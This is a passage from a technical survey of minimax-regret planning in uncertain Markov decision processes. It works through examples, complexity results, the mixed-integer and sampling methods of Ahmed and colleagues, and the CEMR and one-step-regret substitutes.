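| Model | Costs of "direct", A, B | Gap of "direct" | Gap of "go on" | Gap of A | Gap of B | Regret of "go on", then A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
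| 2 | 0.5, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.2, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.2, 0, 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.2, 1, 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.2, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Maximum** | | **1.2** | **0.5** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

At $s_1$, either route has a largest gap of 1, so $R(s_1)=1$. At $s_0$, "direct" has a value of 1.2 and "go on" has a value of $0.5+1=1.5$, so the recursion selects "direct". This is the wrong policy because going on and taking route A has a true maximum regret of 1, lower than the 1.2 of "direct".

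The recursion mistakenly adds the largest gap in one column to the largest gap in another, whereas the maximum regret is the largest sum within a row. The gap of 0.5 for going on occurs only in model 4, where route B is blocked, and the gap of 1 for route A occurs only in models 3 and 7, where route B is clear. To collect both gaps, the opponent has to block route B when the planner goes on and clear it when she reaches the fork.

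The opponent uses $V^*(s_1)=1$ at the first step and $V^*(s_1)=0$ at the second. These values should cancel, but they differ by 1, and adding this to the regret of 0.5 in model 4 gives the total of 1.5.

Randomising improves the result but does not make it optimal. Suppose the opponent must pick one model for each state before the planner's action is drawn. A coin toss at $s_1$ then lowers $R(s_1)$ to 0.5. At $s_0$ the planner takes "direct" with probability 5/17, which gives a value of 12/17, or about 0.71. The true maximum regret of this policy is also about 0.71, whereas always going on and tossing a coin has a maximum regret of 0.5.

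The loss can be much larger in longer problems. Suppose a planner passes through ten states in a row. In each state she can leave, at an unknown cost of either 0 or 9.5, or continue. Continuing is free until the tenth state, where it ends the run at an unknown cost of either 0 or 1. All the costs are independent. Always continuing costs at most 1, so its regret is at most 1. In the recursion, however, continuing has a gap of up to 1 in every state, because the opponent can make leaving free there and everything later expensive. These gaps add up to 10, while leaving at once has a value of 9.5, so the recursion selects leaving, whose true maximum regret is 9.5. The ratio between the two policies' maximum regrets grows without limit as states are added. Ordinary worst-case planning would continue, since that costs at most 1.

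### What remains of the method

The recursion still gives an upper bound on any policy's true maximum regret, because an opponent who may change the model at every step may also keep the same one. In the running example, "go on, then A" has a game value of 1.5 and a true maximum regret of 1, while for "direct" both are 1.2.

Rigter and colleagues also bound the size of the error. If the policy takes at most $H$ steps on average to finish, whatever the opponent does, the value in the game exceeds the true maximum regret by at most

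$$\big(\delta_C+2\,\delta_{V^*}+2\,\delta_T\,C_{\max}H\big)\,H.$$

Here $\delta_C$ is the largest difference between two models in the expected cost of an action, $\delta_{V^*}$ is the largest difference in the optimal value of a state, and $C_{\max}$ is the highest expected cost of a single action. $\delta_T$ limits how much probability can shift between next states when the model changes. In the running example, where the costs are unknown, $\delta_C=\delta_{V^*}=1$, $\delta_T=0$ and $H=2$, so the bound is 6. The actual error for "go on, then A" is 0.5 and no policy has a regret above 1.2, so the bound is not very informative here. It is more useful when the models are nearly alike.

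In the doctoral thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, which reprints the paper, Rigter (2022) withdraws the exactness claim and explains the error in the same way. The recursion takes the optimal values of the next states from the model at the current step, when they should come from the model that applies afterwards. The method is therefore an approximation even for independent uncertainty. Rigter considers this a minor problem, because independent uncertainty is usually unrealistic and the paper's experiments all used coupled models. The experiments still stand, but planners often replace a coupled set with its rectangular hull to make the problem easy, and for regret the replacement would not even give them an exact solution.

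### Why one number per state is not enough

To compute worst-case cost, the planner needs only the highest cost from each later state. To compute regret, she needs to know how each model affects both the cost of her own policy and the cost of the best policy. In the running example, suppose she plans to take route A at $s_1$. Depending on the model, her cost and the lowest possible cost from $s_1$ are (0, 0), (1, 0) or (1, 1). The regret from $s_1$ is the difference between the two costs, which is largest for (1, 0). But at $s_0$, she also has to compare each pair with the cost of "direct". If "direct" costs 0.5, the pair (1, 1) gives a regret of 0.5 at $s_0$, even though its regret from $s_1$ is 0. A correct calculation would have to keep all three pairs. In larger problems, the number of pairs can grow quickly, and the pairs at different states are linked if the process can reach the same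 unknown transition from both.

The underlying difficulty is that an unknown transition may be used by both policies. Making it worse raises the cost of the planner's policy, which increases regret, but it also raises the cost of the best alternative, which reduces it. The worst value can then lie somewhere in between. Engelen and colleagues give an example, restated here in costs. Each step costs 1 until the process reaches a goal, and the discount factor is ½. From the start, the process misses the goal with an unknown probability $x$ and lands in a side state. There, one policy goes back to the start and tries again, while the other gives up and stays in the side state forever. Giving up has an expected cost of $1+x$, and retrying has an expected cost of

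$$\frac{1+x/2}{1-x/4}.$$

| Probability $x$ of missing the goal | Cost of giving up | Cost of retrying | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.429 | 0.071 |
| 0.536 | 1.536 | 1.464 | 0.072 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.692 | 0.058 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If $x=0$, the process never reaches the side state, so the policies have the same cost. They also have the same cost if $x=1$, because retrying always fails. In between, the difference in cost is $x(1-x)/(4-x)$, which is largest at $x=4-2\sqrt3$, where it equals $7-4\sqrt3$, or about 0.072. Since retrying is never worse, this is also the maximum regret of giving up. Checking only the two extremes would therefore wrongly suggest that giving up has no regret. The extremes are enough for finding worst-case cost, because both policies have their highest cost at $x=1$.

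In the running example, the largest regret always occurs at a corner of the set because a run uses each unknown at most once. Here, a planner who retries can go through the same unknown transition many times, so her expected cost is a ratio of two expressions in $x$ instead of a linear function.

This example also shows that the recursion can fail with only one unknown. The value of the game for giving up is 0.25, about three and a half times the true maximum regret. The opponent first sets $x=1$, so that the process is certain to reach the side state. It then sets $x=0$, so that giving up compares badly with a retry that would certainly succeed. Giving up in the side state has a certain outcome, but the opponent still gains from changing the model because the comparator depends on it.

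### Regret against a fixed baseline

One way to simplify the comparison is to fix the comparator in advance. A company or hospital usually has a policy in use already, and may want to replace it only with one that is certain to be at least as good. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, look for the policy that minimises

$$\max_{M\in\mathcal{U}}\big[\,V_M(s_0,\pi)-V_M(s_0,\pi_B)\,\big],$$

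where $\pi_B$ is the baseline policy. The baseline itself scores zero, so the best score is never positive. The chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline in every model in the set.

The usual test for a new policy is stricter than necessary. It accepts the policy only if its highest possible cost is below the baseline's lowest possible cost, even if those costs come from different models. In an example from the paper, restated in costs, the new policy costs 0 in one model and 20 in the other, while the baseline costs 1 and 21. The new policy costs 1 less in both models, but the test rejects it because 20 is greater than 1.

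Randomising can matter here too. Suppose the baseline costs 1 in the first model and 2 in the second, one alternative costs 0 and 2, and another costs 1 and 1. Each alternative beats the baseline in only one model and matches it in the other, so neither guarantees an improvement. Choosing between them by a coin toss has expected costs of 0.5 and 1.5, which is better than the baseline by 0.5 in both models.

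Minimising baseline regret can lead to quite different choices from minimising maximum regret. Suppose the planner in the independent running example already goes on and takes route A. Any other policy does worse than hers in some model, for example when A is clear and B is blocked, so she minimises baseline regret by keeping her policy. Its maximum regret is 1, although the coin toss has a maximum regret of only 0.5. Keeping her policy ensures that she does no worse than she does now, but she may miss a much better option, which is the risk that minimax regret limits.

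Fixing the comparator does not make the problem easy in general. Petrik and colleagues argue that even finding the model with the largest gap between two given policies is NP-hard when the uncertainty set limits the error separately for each state-action pair. For a single policy, the opponent's search for the worst model is an ordinary MDP. With two policies, the opponent must find one choice of transition probabilities that is bad for one policy and good for the other, which amounts to using a single policy in two different MDPs. Engelen and colleagues later pointed out that the published proof covers only a restricted class of policies, and gave a proof without that restriction.

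The problem is easy if the planner knows the baseline's transitions exactly. The baseline then has the same cost in every model, so minimising baseline regret is the same as minimising worst-case cost. A simple approximate method is therefore to treat the baseline's transitions as known, keep the uncertainty about all other actions, and solve an ordinary robust MDP. This is often reasonable because most of the data usually comes from running the baseline. With too little data, though, the new policy is no longer guaranteed to be at least as good as the baseline.

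Petrik and colleagues tested this on models of customers using an online system and of trading electricity with a battery. In the customer problem, averaged over 40 runs, the approximate method did much better than the alternatives when there were few samples, because it changed the baseline's actions only where the model was reliable. Planning as if the estimated model were correct sometimes produced a policy much worse than the baseline.

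### How hard is minimax regret?

In the original definition of regret, the comparator varies with the model, because the opponent can use the best policy for whichever model it picks. Engelen and colleagues determined how hard this version is for several kinds of uncertainty set, and Lutz and colleagues did the same for finite lists of models. The table shows the results for a single stationary policy, where the question is whether the maximum regret is at most a given number. "Region" means a set described by linear constraints on the transition probabilities.

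| Task | Uncertainty set | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a given policy | finite list | easy | one MDP per model |
| Check a given policy | (s,a)-rectangular region | coNP-hard, and at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots | Engelen and colleagues |
| Check a given policy | coupled region | $\forall\mathbb{R}$-complete | Engelen and colleagues |
| Find a randomised policy | (s,a)-rectangular region | NP-hard and coNP-hard | Engelen and colleagues |
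| Find a randomised policy | coupled region | $\forall\mathbb{R}$-hard | Engelen and colleagues |
| Find a deterministic policy | (s,a)-rectangular region without loops | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | Engelen and colleagues |
| Find a deterministic policy | finite list | NP-hard | Lutz and colleagues |

NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, such as a solution to a puzzle, and coNP contains those for which a "no" answer has one. Finding the randomised policy with the smallest maximum regret on a rectangular region is hard for both classes, so there is probably no short proof in either direction. If a planner computes a policy and says that no other policy has a smaller maximum regret, others may have no quick way to confirm it.

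**Two policies can replace a coupling.** The coNP-hardness proof shows why independence does not help. It starts from a logical formula, a list of clauses that must all be true. For example, the clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" cannot all be true together. In the UMDP, the opponent sets the variables by choosing transitions, and each appearance of a variable has its own transition. A rectangular set does not force these transitions to agree, so the opponent can satisfy all four clauses by making $a$ true in the first two and false in the last two.

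Engelen and colleagues detect inconsistent assignments with a second policy that uses the same transitions. The first policy gives the opponent 1 point if every clause is true. The second picks a variable at random and gives 1 point if all its appearances agree. If the formula can be satisfied, the opponent can get 2 points. Otherwise, it must leave a clause false or be inconsistent about at least one variable, so with $n$ variables it gets at most $2-1/n$. In the example, being inconsistent about $a$ alone gives 1.5. Deciding whether the gap between the two policies can reach 2 therefore settles whether the formula has a solution.

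To turn this into a statement about regret, the proof changes the costs so that one of the two policies is optimal in every model. The regret of the other policy is then the gap between the two plus a known constant. For the problem of finding a policy, the proof also gives unwanted actions such high costs that the planner has no reason to take them. The unknowns are as simple as those in the running example, where an action leads to one of two states with any probability between 0 and 1.

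Square roots, such as the one in the retry example's value $7-4\sqrt3$, create a different kind of difficulty. A larger problem can combine many small ones of this type, so that its maximum regret is a sum of square roots. Checking the regret against a threshold then requires deciding whether a sum such as $\sqrt{a_1}+\dots+\sqrt{a_m}$ is at most a given whole number. The two sides can agree to a great many decimal places, and nobody has proved that a manageable number of digits is always enough to tell them apart. In practice a small tolerance avoids the problem, so it matters mainly for methods that guarantee an exact optimum.

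The planner's best mixing probability can also be irrational. Engelen and colleagues build small problems in which she takes one of two actions with probability $x$. With simple numbers filled in, her maximum regret is the larger of

$$\frac{4(1-x)}{2-x}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{2x}{1+x}.$$

The first falls as $x$ rises and the second grows, so the best choice is where they are equal, at $x=\sqrt3-1$, or about 0.73. The maximum regret there is about 0.85.

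**Coupled regions.** Coupling makes it harder still to check a policy. The class $\forall\mathbb{R}$ consists of problems that amount to asking whether polynomial inequalities hold for all real numbers. If a chain of three steps continues with probabilities $p$, $p$ and $r$, and otherwise stops, it reaches the end with probability $p^2r$. The set must be coupled to keep the first two probabilities equal. Engelen and colleagues choose at random between several chains, with suitable costs at their ends, and can make the expected cost equal to any polynomial. Checking whether a policy has zero regret is then as hard as checking whether a polynomial is ever positive. All the problems in the table can be solved exactly with a reasonable amount of memory, but the algorithms may take exponential time.

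**Deterministic policies.** Limiting the planner to deterministic policies does not make the problem easy, even when no run can visit a state twice. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ covers questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, some condition holds?", where the choice here is a policy and the reply is a model. The restriction also changes the problem, because randomised policies may do better, as the coin toss does in the running example.

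**Finite lists.** If the uncertainty set is a list of models, the planner can easily check a policy by calculating its regret in each one. Finding the best policy is still hard, as Lutz and colleagues prove using another logical formula, with three variables or negated variables in each clause. There is one model for each clause and one state for each variable, and the planner's action in a state sets that variable to true or false. If her choice makes the clause true, the run ends well. Otherwise it moves to the next variable. If no choice makes the clause true, the run ends badly, which we can give a cost of 1.

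For example, let the clauses be "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$" and "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". A policy that sets $x_1$ to true and the others to false has zero regret, because it ends well at the first state of the first model and at the second state of the second model. A policy that sets $x_1$ and $x_2$ to true and $x_3$ to false ends badly in the second model, with a regret of 1. In general, a policy with zero regret exists exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. Randomising does not help, since a randomised policy has zero regret only if every action it might take is safe, and the planner could then pick any one of those actions in each state.

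The original proof uses a reward for success and does not account for discounting, which makes an early success worth more than a late one. Replacing this reward with a penalty for failure makes the argument work under discounting too, because a policy that never fails incurs no penalty however long it takes.

In this construction, the lowest achievable cost is zero in every model, so regret equals cost. The proof therefore also shows that worst-case planning with stationary policies is hard for a list of models. The difficulty comes from the links within the list, as it did for worst-case cost in the section on rectangularity. For rectangular regions, by contrast, the worst-case problem is easy, so the difficulty is due to regret alone.

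### Cases that stay easy

These are worst-case results, and several special cases are much easier. The simplest is comparing two policies that share no unknown transitions. On an (s,a)-rectangular set, the opponent can maximize one policy's cost without affecting the other's. The largest gap is therefore the highest cost of one policy minus the lowest cost of the other, and robust value iteration finds both quickly, as Engelen and colleagues note. In the running example, always taking route A has a highest cost of 1 and always taking route B has a lowest cost of 0, so the gap is 1. This subtraction fails when comparing always taking A with the coin toss, because both policies use route A. It gives a gap of 1, but the true gap is 0.5.

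If a policy uses no unknown transitions or costs, its maximum regret is also easy to calculate. Its cost is the same in every model, so the opponent only has to find the model with the lowest achievable cost. It can do this state by state, using a version of the robust Bellman equation that takes the best distribution for each action instead of the worst. This mirrors the case in which the planner knows the baseline's transitions. If "direct" were known to cost 0.5 in the running example, its maximum regret would be $0.5-0$. Finding the best policy remains hard because most policies use unknown transitions.

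Regret is also easier if the planner knows all the transitions and only the costs are uncertain, which is the setting that Regan and Boutilier and Xu and Mannor studied in 2009. How often a policy takes each action is then the same in every model. Write $x(s,a)$ for the expected number of times that it takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted, and $c_i(s,a)$ for the expected cost of the action in model $i$. The cost of the policy is linear in both. The comparator is a minimum of such linear functions, so regret is convex in the costs and its maximum lies at a corner of the set. Given a list of the corners, the planner can find the best randomised policy by solving

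$$\min_{x\ge0,\,z}\ z\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c_i(s,a)-V_i^*(s_0)\le z\ \text{ for every corner } i,$$

together with linear conditions which make sure that the process enters each state as often as it leaves it. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve routinely. In the running example, the eight models are the corners, and the solution is to go on and take each route half the time, with $z=0.5$.

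The method is practical only when there are few corners. Each independent unknown cost doubles the number of corners, so 20 unknown costs give about a million and 50 give about $10^{15}$. Rectangularity is a disadvantage here, because a coupled set that allows only a few combinations of costs is easier to handle than the independent set that contains it.

Finally, if the lowest achievable cost is the same in every model, as in the coupled version of the running example, any method that minimises worst-case cost also minimises regret. This case is trivial on an (s,a)-rectangular set, because the lowest worst-case cost equals the lowest achievable cost in some model. If that cost is the same in all models, the policy that minimises worst-case cost is optimal in every model and has no regret.

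## What can be done with a finite sample of models?

Finding the minimax regret policy for a finite list of models is NP-hard, but the problem can be written in a form that commercial optimisation software accepts, and there are faster substitutes. Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues developed both approaches for problems with uncertain transitions and costs in *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2013). Ahmed and colleagues added a second substitute and larger experiments in 2017.

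### Sampling whole models

Because each entry in the list is a complete model, the list keeps any links between states. Ahmed and colleagues' entries also cover every time step, so they keep links over time, such as a storm that closes a route for the rest of the day. In the coupled version of the running example, the list consists of models 2, 3, 6 and 7. If the modeller instead sampled the two routes separately, each blocked with probability one half, about half of the sampled models would have both routes clear or both blocked, which the landslide report rules out.

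Lists suit independent unknowns less well, because the number of possible models soon becomes far too large for a list of 15 to cover.

### The optimisation problem

Ahmed and colleagues look for a policy that depends on the state and the time step, over a horizon of $H$ steps. Write $\pi_t(s,a)$ for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$, and number the models $i=1,\dots,n$. The planner first solves each model separately to find its lowest achievable cost $V_i^*(s_0)$. She then solves

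$$\min_{\pi,\,z}\ z\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{i,0}(s_0)-V_i^*(s_0)\le z\ \text{ for every model } i,$$

$$V_{i,t}(s)=\sum_a\pi_t(s,a)\,Q_{i,t}(s,a),$$

$$Q_{i,t}(s,a)=c_{i,t}(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T_{i,t}(s,a,s')\,V_{i,t+1}(s').$$

Here $c_{i,t}(s,a)$ is the expected immediate cost and $Q_{i,t}(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ and then following the policy. The same probabilities $\pi_t(s,a)$ appear in every model, so the planner must use one policy for all of them.

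The second line multiplies two unknowns, because $Q_{i,t}$ depends on the policy at later steps. In the running example, the expected cost contains the product of $1-d$ and $q$. The linear program for uncertain costs in the previous section avoids such products by using the frequencies of actions as its unknowns. With uncertain transitions, these frequencies differ between models, and requiring a single policy to produce all of them reintroduces the products.

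**Deterministic policies.** If the planner may not randomise, each $\pi_t(s,a)$ is 0 or 1, and the program can express the product exactly with linear constraints. Assume that costs are never negative, and let $K$ be a number at least as large as any $Q$. For each product, the program adds a variable $w$ with

$$0\le w\le K\pi,\qquad Q-K(1-\pi)\le w\le Q.$$

These constraints give $w=Q$ when $\pi=1$ and $w=0$ when $\pi=0$. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. The 2013 paper puts the constraints on $V$ for all actions at once, which would force $V$ to zero whenever the policy rejects an action. The 2017 version correctly uses a separate variable for each action.

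Solvers for such programs begin by letting the whole-number variables take fractions, which gives a lower bound on the answer, but this bound can be weak. For the choice between routes A and B alone, with exactly one blocked, the best deterministic policy has a maximum regret of 1. The relaxed program gives 0.5 with $K=1$ and 0 with $K=2$, and 0 is a useless bound because regret is never negative. The solver then has to fix the choices one by one, and the number of combinations grows exponentially.

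Lutz and colleagues tested a version for stationary policies on 13 problems with 5 to 20 models, allowing five minutes per problem. The solver proved its answer optimal on three of them. On a disaster rescue problem with 100 states and 20 models, its best policy had a maximum regret of 9.28. Solving each model separately and keeping the best of the 20 resulting policies gave a maximum regret of 1.58 in under a second.

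**Randomised policies.** When $\pi$ can take any value between 0 and 1, Ahmed and colleagues rewrite the product as a difference of squares:

$$\pi Q=u^2-v^2,\qquad u=\frac{Q+\pi}{2},\quad v=\frac{Q-\pi}{2}.$$

They then replace each square with straight lines between a few chosen break points. For example, let $\pi=0.4$ and $Q=0.8$, so that $u=0.6$ and $v=0.2$, and put break points at 0, 0.5 and 1. The line from 0.5 to 1 gives 0.40 for $u^2$ instead of 0.36, and the line from 0 to 0.5 gives 0.10 for $v^2$ instead of 0.04. The program therefore uses $0.40-0.10=0.30$ for the product $\pi Q$ instead of 0.32.

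If the squares of neighbouring break points differ by $\epsilon$, each square is off by at most $\epsilon/4$. Over the whole horizon, the error in the regret is at most

$$\frac{|A|\,\epsilon\,(1-\gamma^{H-1})}{4(1-\gamma)},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The last step adds no error because its costs are known in each model. With four actions, five steps, a discount factor of 0.95 and six break points for squares between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.74. This is large compared with the maximum regrets of roughly 1.4 to 2.3 in the disaster rescue experiments, which used three to six break points. More break points tighten the bound but slow the solver. Once she has a policy, though, the planner can compute its regret on the list exactly.

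A smaller program is faster to solve, so Ahmed and colleagues first drop actions that cannot be useful. They drop an action if there is a single other action whose highest possible cost, in every model, is no more than the dropped action's lowest possible cost in that model.

Dropping every action that is not optimal in any model is simpler, but it can remove the best choice. Suppose the coupled version of the running example also has a route C that always costs 0.4. In each model either A or B costs nothing, so C is never optimal. Yet always taking C has a maximum regret of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the coin toss. Rigter and colleagues use the simpler rule and found that it saved time with little harm in their tests.

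### Which models to put on the list

The program grows with the number of models, so Ahmed and colleagues generate many and keep a few that differ as much as possible. They treat two models as different if their optimal policies differ. For each state, action and time step, let $p$ be the share of models on the list in which that action is optimal. Its entropy is

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is zero if the models agree and largest if they split evenly. The method adds up the entropies and repeatedly includes the model that raises the total most.

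In the running example, a list of models 2 and 3 has an entropy of about 1.39, because route A is optimal in one and route B in the other. Models 2 and 6 share an optimal policy, so a list of those two has an entropy of zero.

However, the rule does not account for how large the regret from a mistake is. Models 2 and 6 differ only in the cost of "direct", which is 0.5 in model 2 and 1.2 in model 6. On a list of models 2 and 3, always taking "direct" has a maximum regret of 0.5, the same as going on and tossing a coin. A solver could therefore return "direct", whose regret in model 6 is 1.2. Replacing model 2 with model 6 would prevent this but leave the entropy unchanged.

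Ahmed and colleagues compared the greedy rule with random selection on a grid of 16 cells, using a pool of 250 models. The greedy rule needed fewer models to reach a given accuracy, and its results varied less. With 15 greedily chosen models, a policy's maximum regret over the whole pool was within 10 percent of its maximum regret over those 15. The comparison somewhat favours the greedy rule, because it used the optimal policies of all 250 models to choose the 15.

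### What a sample reveals about other models

To judge whether 15 models are enough, Ahmed and colleagues use a standard technique from stochastic optimisation called sample average approximation:

1. Draw several lists of models, solve the regret problem for each, and average the optimal values.
2. Pick one of the resulting policies and compute its regret on a much larger list.
3. Take the difference between the two numbers as an estimate of how far the policy is from optimal.

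With 15 models, the estimated gap was below 0.1 in three settings with different amounts of uncertainty. Its variance was higher in the more uncertain settings.

For maximum regret, a small gap is weaker evidence than it seems. The average in the first step is a valid lower bound on the minimax regret over the whole uncertainty set, since adding models to a list can never lower its minimax regret. But the figure from the second step is also a lower bound, on the policy's maximum regret over that set. If both lists miss the same rare bad model, the gap can be zero while the true maximum regret is large. If one model in a hundred is very bad for the policy, a random list of 250 models misses all the bad ones with probability 0.08. If one in a thousand is very bad, that probability is 0.78.

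A planner who can draw models at random from a fixed distribution can get a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose the planner fixes a policy, then draws $N$ new models and records the highest regret. The probability that more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of models, weighted by the distribution, have a higher regret is at most $(1-\epsilon)^N$, because all $N$ draws would have had to miss those models. For $N=250$, setting this bound to 0.01 gives $\epsilon\approx0.018$, so with 99 percent confidence at most about 1.8 percent of models have a higher regret. The guarantee does not limit how high the regret is on those models, and it depends on the distribution, which a UMDP does not include.

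*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) extends this argument to models that the planner knows only from simulated runs. For each new model, the method computes an interval for every transition probability and then bounds the policy's performance over all models that fit the intervals. With 300 test models and 99 percent confidence, the policy would do worse than its guaranteed performance on at most 2.7 percent of models, compared with 1.5 percent if the models were known exactly. The measured share was between 0.2 and 0.5 percent. The planner can get a better guarantee by ignoring the worst few test models, but this increases the risk, and ignoring the worst ten raised the limit from 2.7 to 7.5 percent.

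Schnitzer and colleagues measured success probabilities and expected rewards, but their theorem covers any performance measure that the planner can bound in each model. A safe bound on regret is the policy's highest cost over the intervals minus the lowest achievable cost. This bound may be loose because the two costs can come from different models. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtains tighter guarantees than the interval method from the same number of runs by using the observed results directly. Applying this approach to regret would take more work, because a run gives the policy's cost but not the lowest cost achievable in that model.

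The simple argument requires test models that played no part in choosing the policy. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, instead use every sampled model for planning. Their guarantee is stronger when there are fewer models whose removal would change the policy. With 200 models and 99.999 percent confidence, the limit on the share of worse models was between 15 and 52 percent on nine of the ten problems that their main algorithm solved, and useless on the tenth. The measured share was below 10 percent on all ten. Their objective is the worst-case probability of completing a task, and they give no results for regret.

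Rickard and colleagues also warn against letting the policy use the whole history. Such a policy can do better on the sampled models by telling them apart during the run, but this is overfitting if the true model is not among them.

### Adding up immediate losses

The mixed-integer programs become slow even for small problems, so Ahmed and colleagues propose a substitute for regret that is easier to minimise. Cumulative expected myopic regret (CEMR) compares each action with the one that has the lowest immediate cost, ignoring what happens afterwards. In a single model, with expected immediate cost $c(s,a)$ and leaving out the time step, it obeys

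$$\text{cemr}(s,\pi)=\sum_a\pi(s,a)\Big[c(s,a)-\min_{a'}c(s,a')+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\text{cemr}(s',\pi)\Big].$$

This is the regret Bellman equation with a different gap. The true gap of an action includes its effect on all later costs, whereas CEMR counts only the loss at that step.

In the running example, going on has zero cost, so CEMR never counts it as a mistake. It counts the full cost of "direct" as a loss, even when both routes are blocked and "direct" is the right choice.

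| Model | Costs of "direct", A, B | Regret of "direct" | CEMR of "direct" | Regret of "go on", then A | CEMR of "go on", then A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.2, 1, 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.2, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

Over all eight models, the maxima happen to agree: 1.2 for "direct", 1 for "go on, then A", and 0.5 for the coin toss. Minimising CEMR therefore gives the right policy here.

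Agreement like this is not guaranteed, even without uncertainty. Suppose "direct" is known to cost 0.3 and both routes 1. The CEMR of "direct" is 0.3 and that of going on is 0, so a planner who minimises CEMR goes on and incurs a cost of 1. Ahmed and colleagues give an example with three cells in a row and three time steps, restated here in costs. A step costs 2 in the first two cells, while in the third it costs 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. The cost doesn't depend on the action, so every policy has a CEMR of zero. A planner who minimises CEMR may therefore stay in the first cell, which has a regret of 2 in the second model.

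**How far apart can the two be?** The 2013 paper states that CEMR is never larger than regret. Model 4 disproves this, since "direct" has a CEMR of 0.5 and no regret. The 2017 paper replaces the claim with a bound in each direction. Let $l_t(s)$ and $h_t(s)$ be the lowest and highest immediate cost of any action in state $s$ at step $t$. Then

$$\text{reg}-\text{cemr}\le\max_t\Big[\max_s l_t(s)-\min_s l_t(s)\Big]\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma},$$

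$$\text{cemr}-\text{reg}\le\max_{t<H-1}\Big[\max_s h_t(s)-\min_s l_t(s)\Big]\frac{1-\gamma^{H-1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first bound is large when some states have much higher costs than others whatever the planner does, because CEMR leaves out the cost of ending up in a bad state. The second holds because a policy can follow $\pi$ until the last step and then take the lowest-cost action. The optimal policy costs no more than this one, so regret is at least the immediate loss at the last step, and CEMR can exceed regret only because of losses at earlier steps.

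With five steps and a discount factor of 0.95, the factor in the first bound is about 4.5. If the minimum cost in every state is between 0 and 0.1, regret exceeds CEMR by at most 0.45. If the minimum cost is 0 in some states and 1 in others, the bound is 4.5, which is already the highest possible discounted total when no step costs more than 1.

If the lowest immediate cost is the same in every state, CEMR equals regret. A reviewer of *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* pointed out in the NeurIPS review file that always taking the action with the lowest immediate cost is then optimal, so the condition covers only problems that need no planning.

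**When CEMR is fast.** Immediate losses depend only on the current step's parameters, not on $V^*$. If the unknowns are independent, the planner can therefore minimise maximum CEMR exactly by working backwards from the last step. At each state and step, she solves a small linear program to find the action probabilities with the lowest worst-case sum of immediate loss and later CEMR. On the independent running example, this gives the true minimax regret policy, the coin toss, whereas applying the same recursion to the true gaps in the previous section gave a worse policy.

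If the unknowns are independent, the planner can also sample each time step separately. Fifty samples at each of 20 steps represent $50^{20}$, or about $10^{34}$, complete models, but the calculation handles only 50 samples at a time. If the unknowns are coupled, this advantage disappears, and minimising CEMR requires a mixed-integer program of the same kind as before.

### Changing one time step

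The second substitute is one-step regret (OSR). Ahmed and colleagues define the OSR of a policy in a model as the lowest regret that the planner can reach by changing the policy at no more than one time step.

Taken literally, this is a poor objective. In the coupled version of the running example, "go on, then A" has an OSR of zero in all four models, because switching to B at the second step removes the regret whenever A is blocked. But its maximum regret is 1, because the useful change differs between models and the planner does not know which model she is in.

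The algorithm of Ahmed and colleagues avoids this problem because it applies each change to all the models at once. It starts from a random policy, then goes through the time steps from last to first. At each step $\tau$ it keeps the rest of the policy fixed and finds the action probabilities that minimise the maximum regret over the list. The cost in model $i$ is

$$\text{cost before step }\tau\;+\;\sum_s x_{i,\tau}(s)\sum_a\pi_\tau(s,a)\,Q_{i,\tau}(s,a),$$

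where $x_{i,\tau}(s)$ is the discounted probability of being in state $s$ at step $\tau$. This probability depends only on earlier steps, and $Q_{i,\tau}$ depends only on later ones. Neither changes when the planner changes step $\tau$, so the cost is linear in the probabilities $\pi_\tau(s,a)$ and a linear program finds the best ones. The algorithm repeats the pass until the maximum regret falls by less than a small tolerance.

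Suppose the starting policy in the coupled example takes "direct" half the time and otherwise goes on and takes route A. Its maximum regret is 1.1, in model 7. The algorithm first changes the second step to a coin toss, which lowers the maximum to 0.85. It then changes the first step to always going on, which lowers the maximum to 0.5, the optimum.

The algorithm can also get stuck when no change to a single step lowers the maximum regret. Suppose "direct" never costs more than 0.8, and the starting policy always takes "direct" but would take route A if it went on. Changing the route has no effect because the run never reaches $s_1$. Going on with any positive probability, while keeping route A, raises the maximum regret above 0.8, and always going on raises it to 1. Changing both steps together would lower it to 0.5. In this example, the algorithm doesn't get stuck if the starting policy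 has any positive probability of going on.

### The experiments

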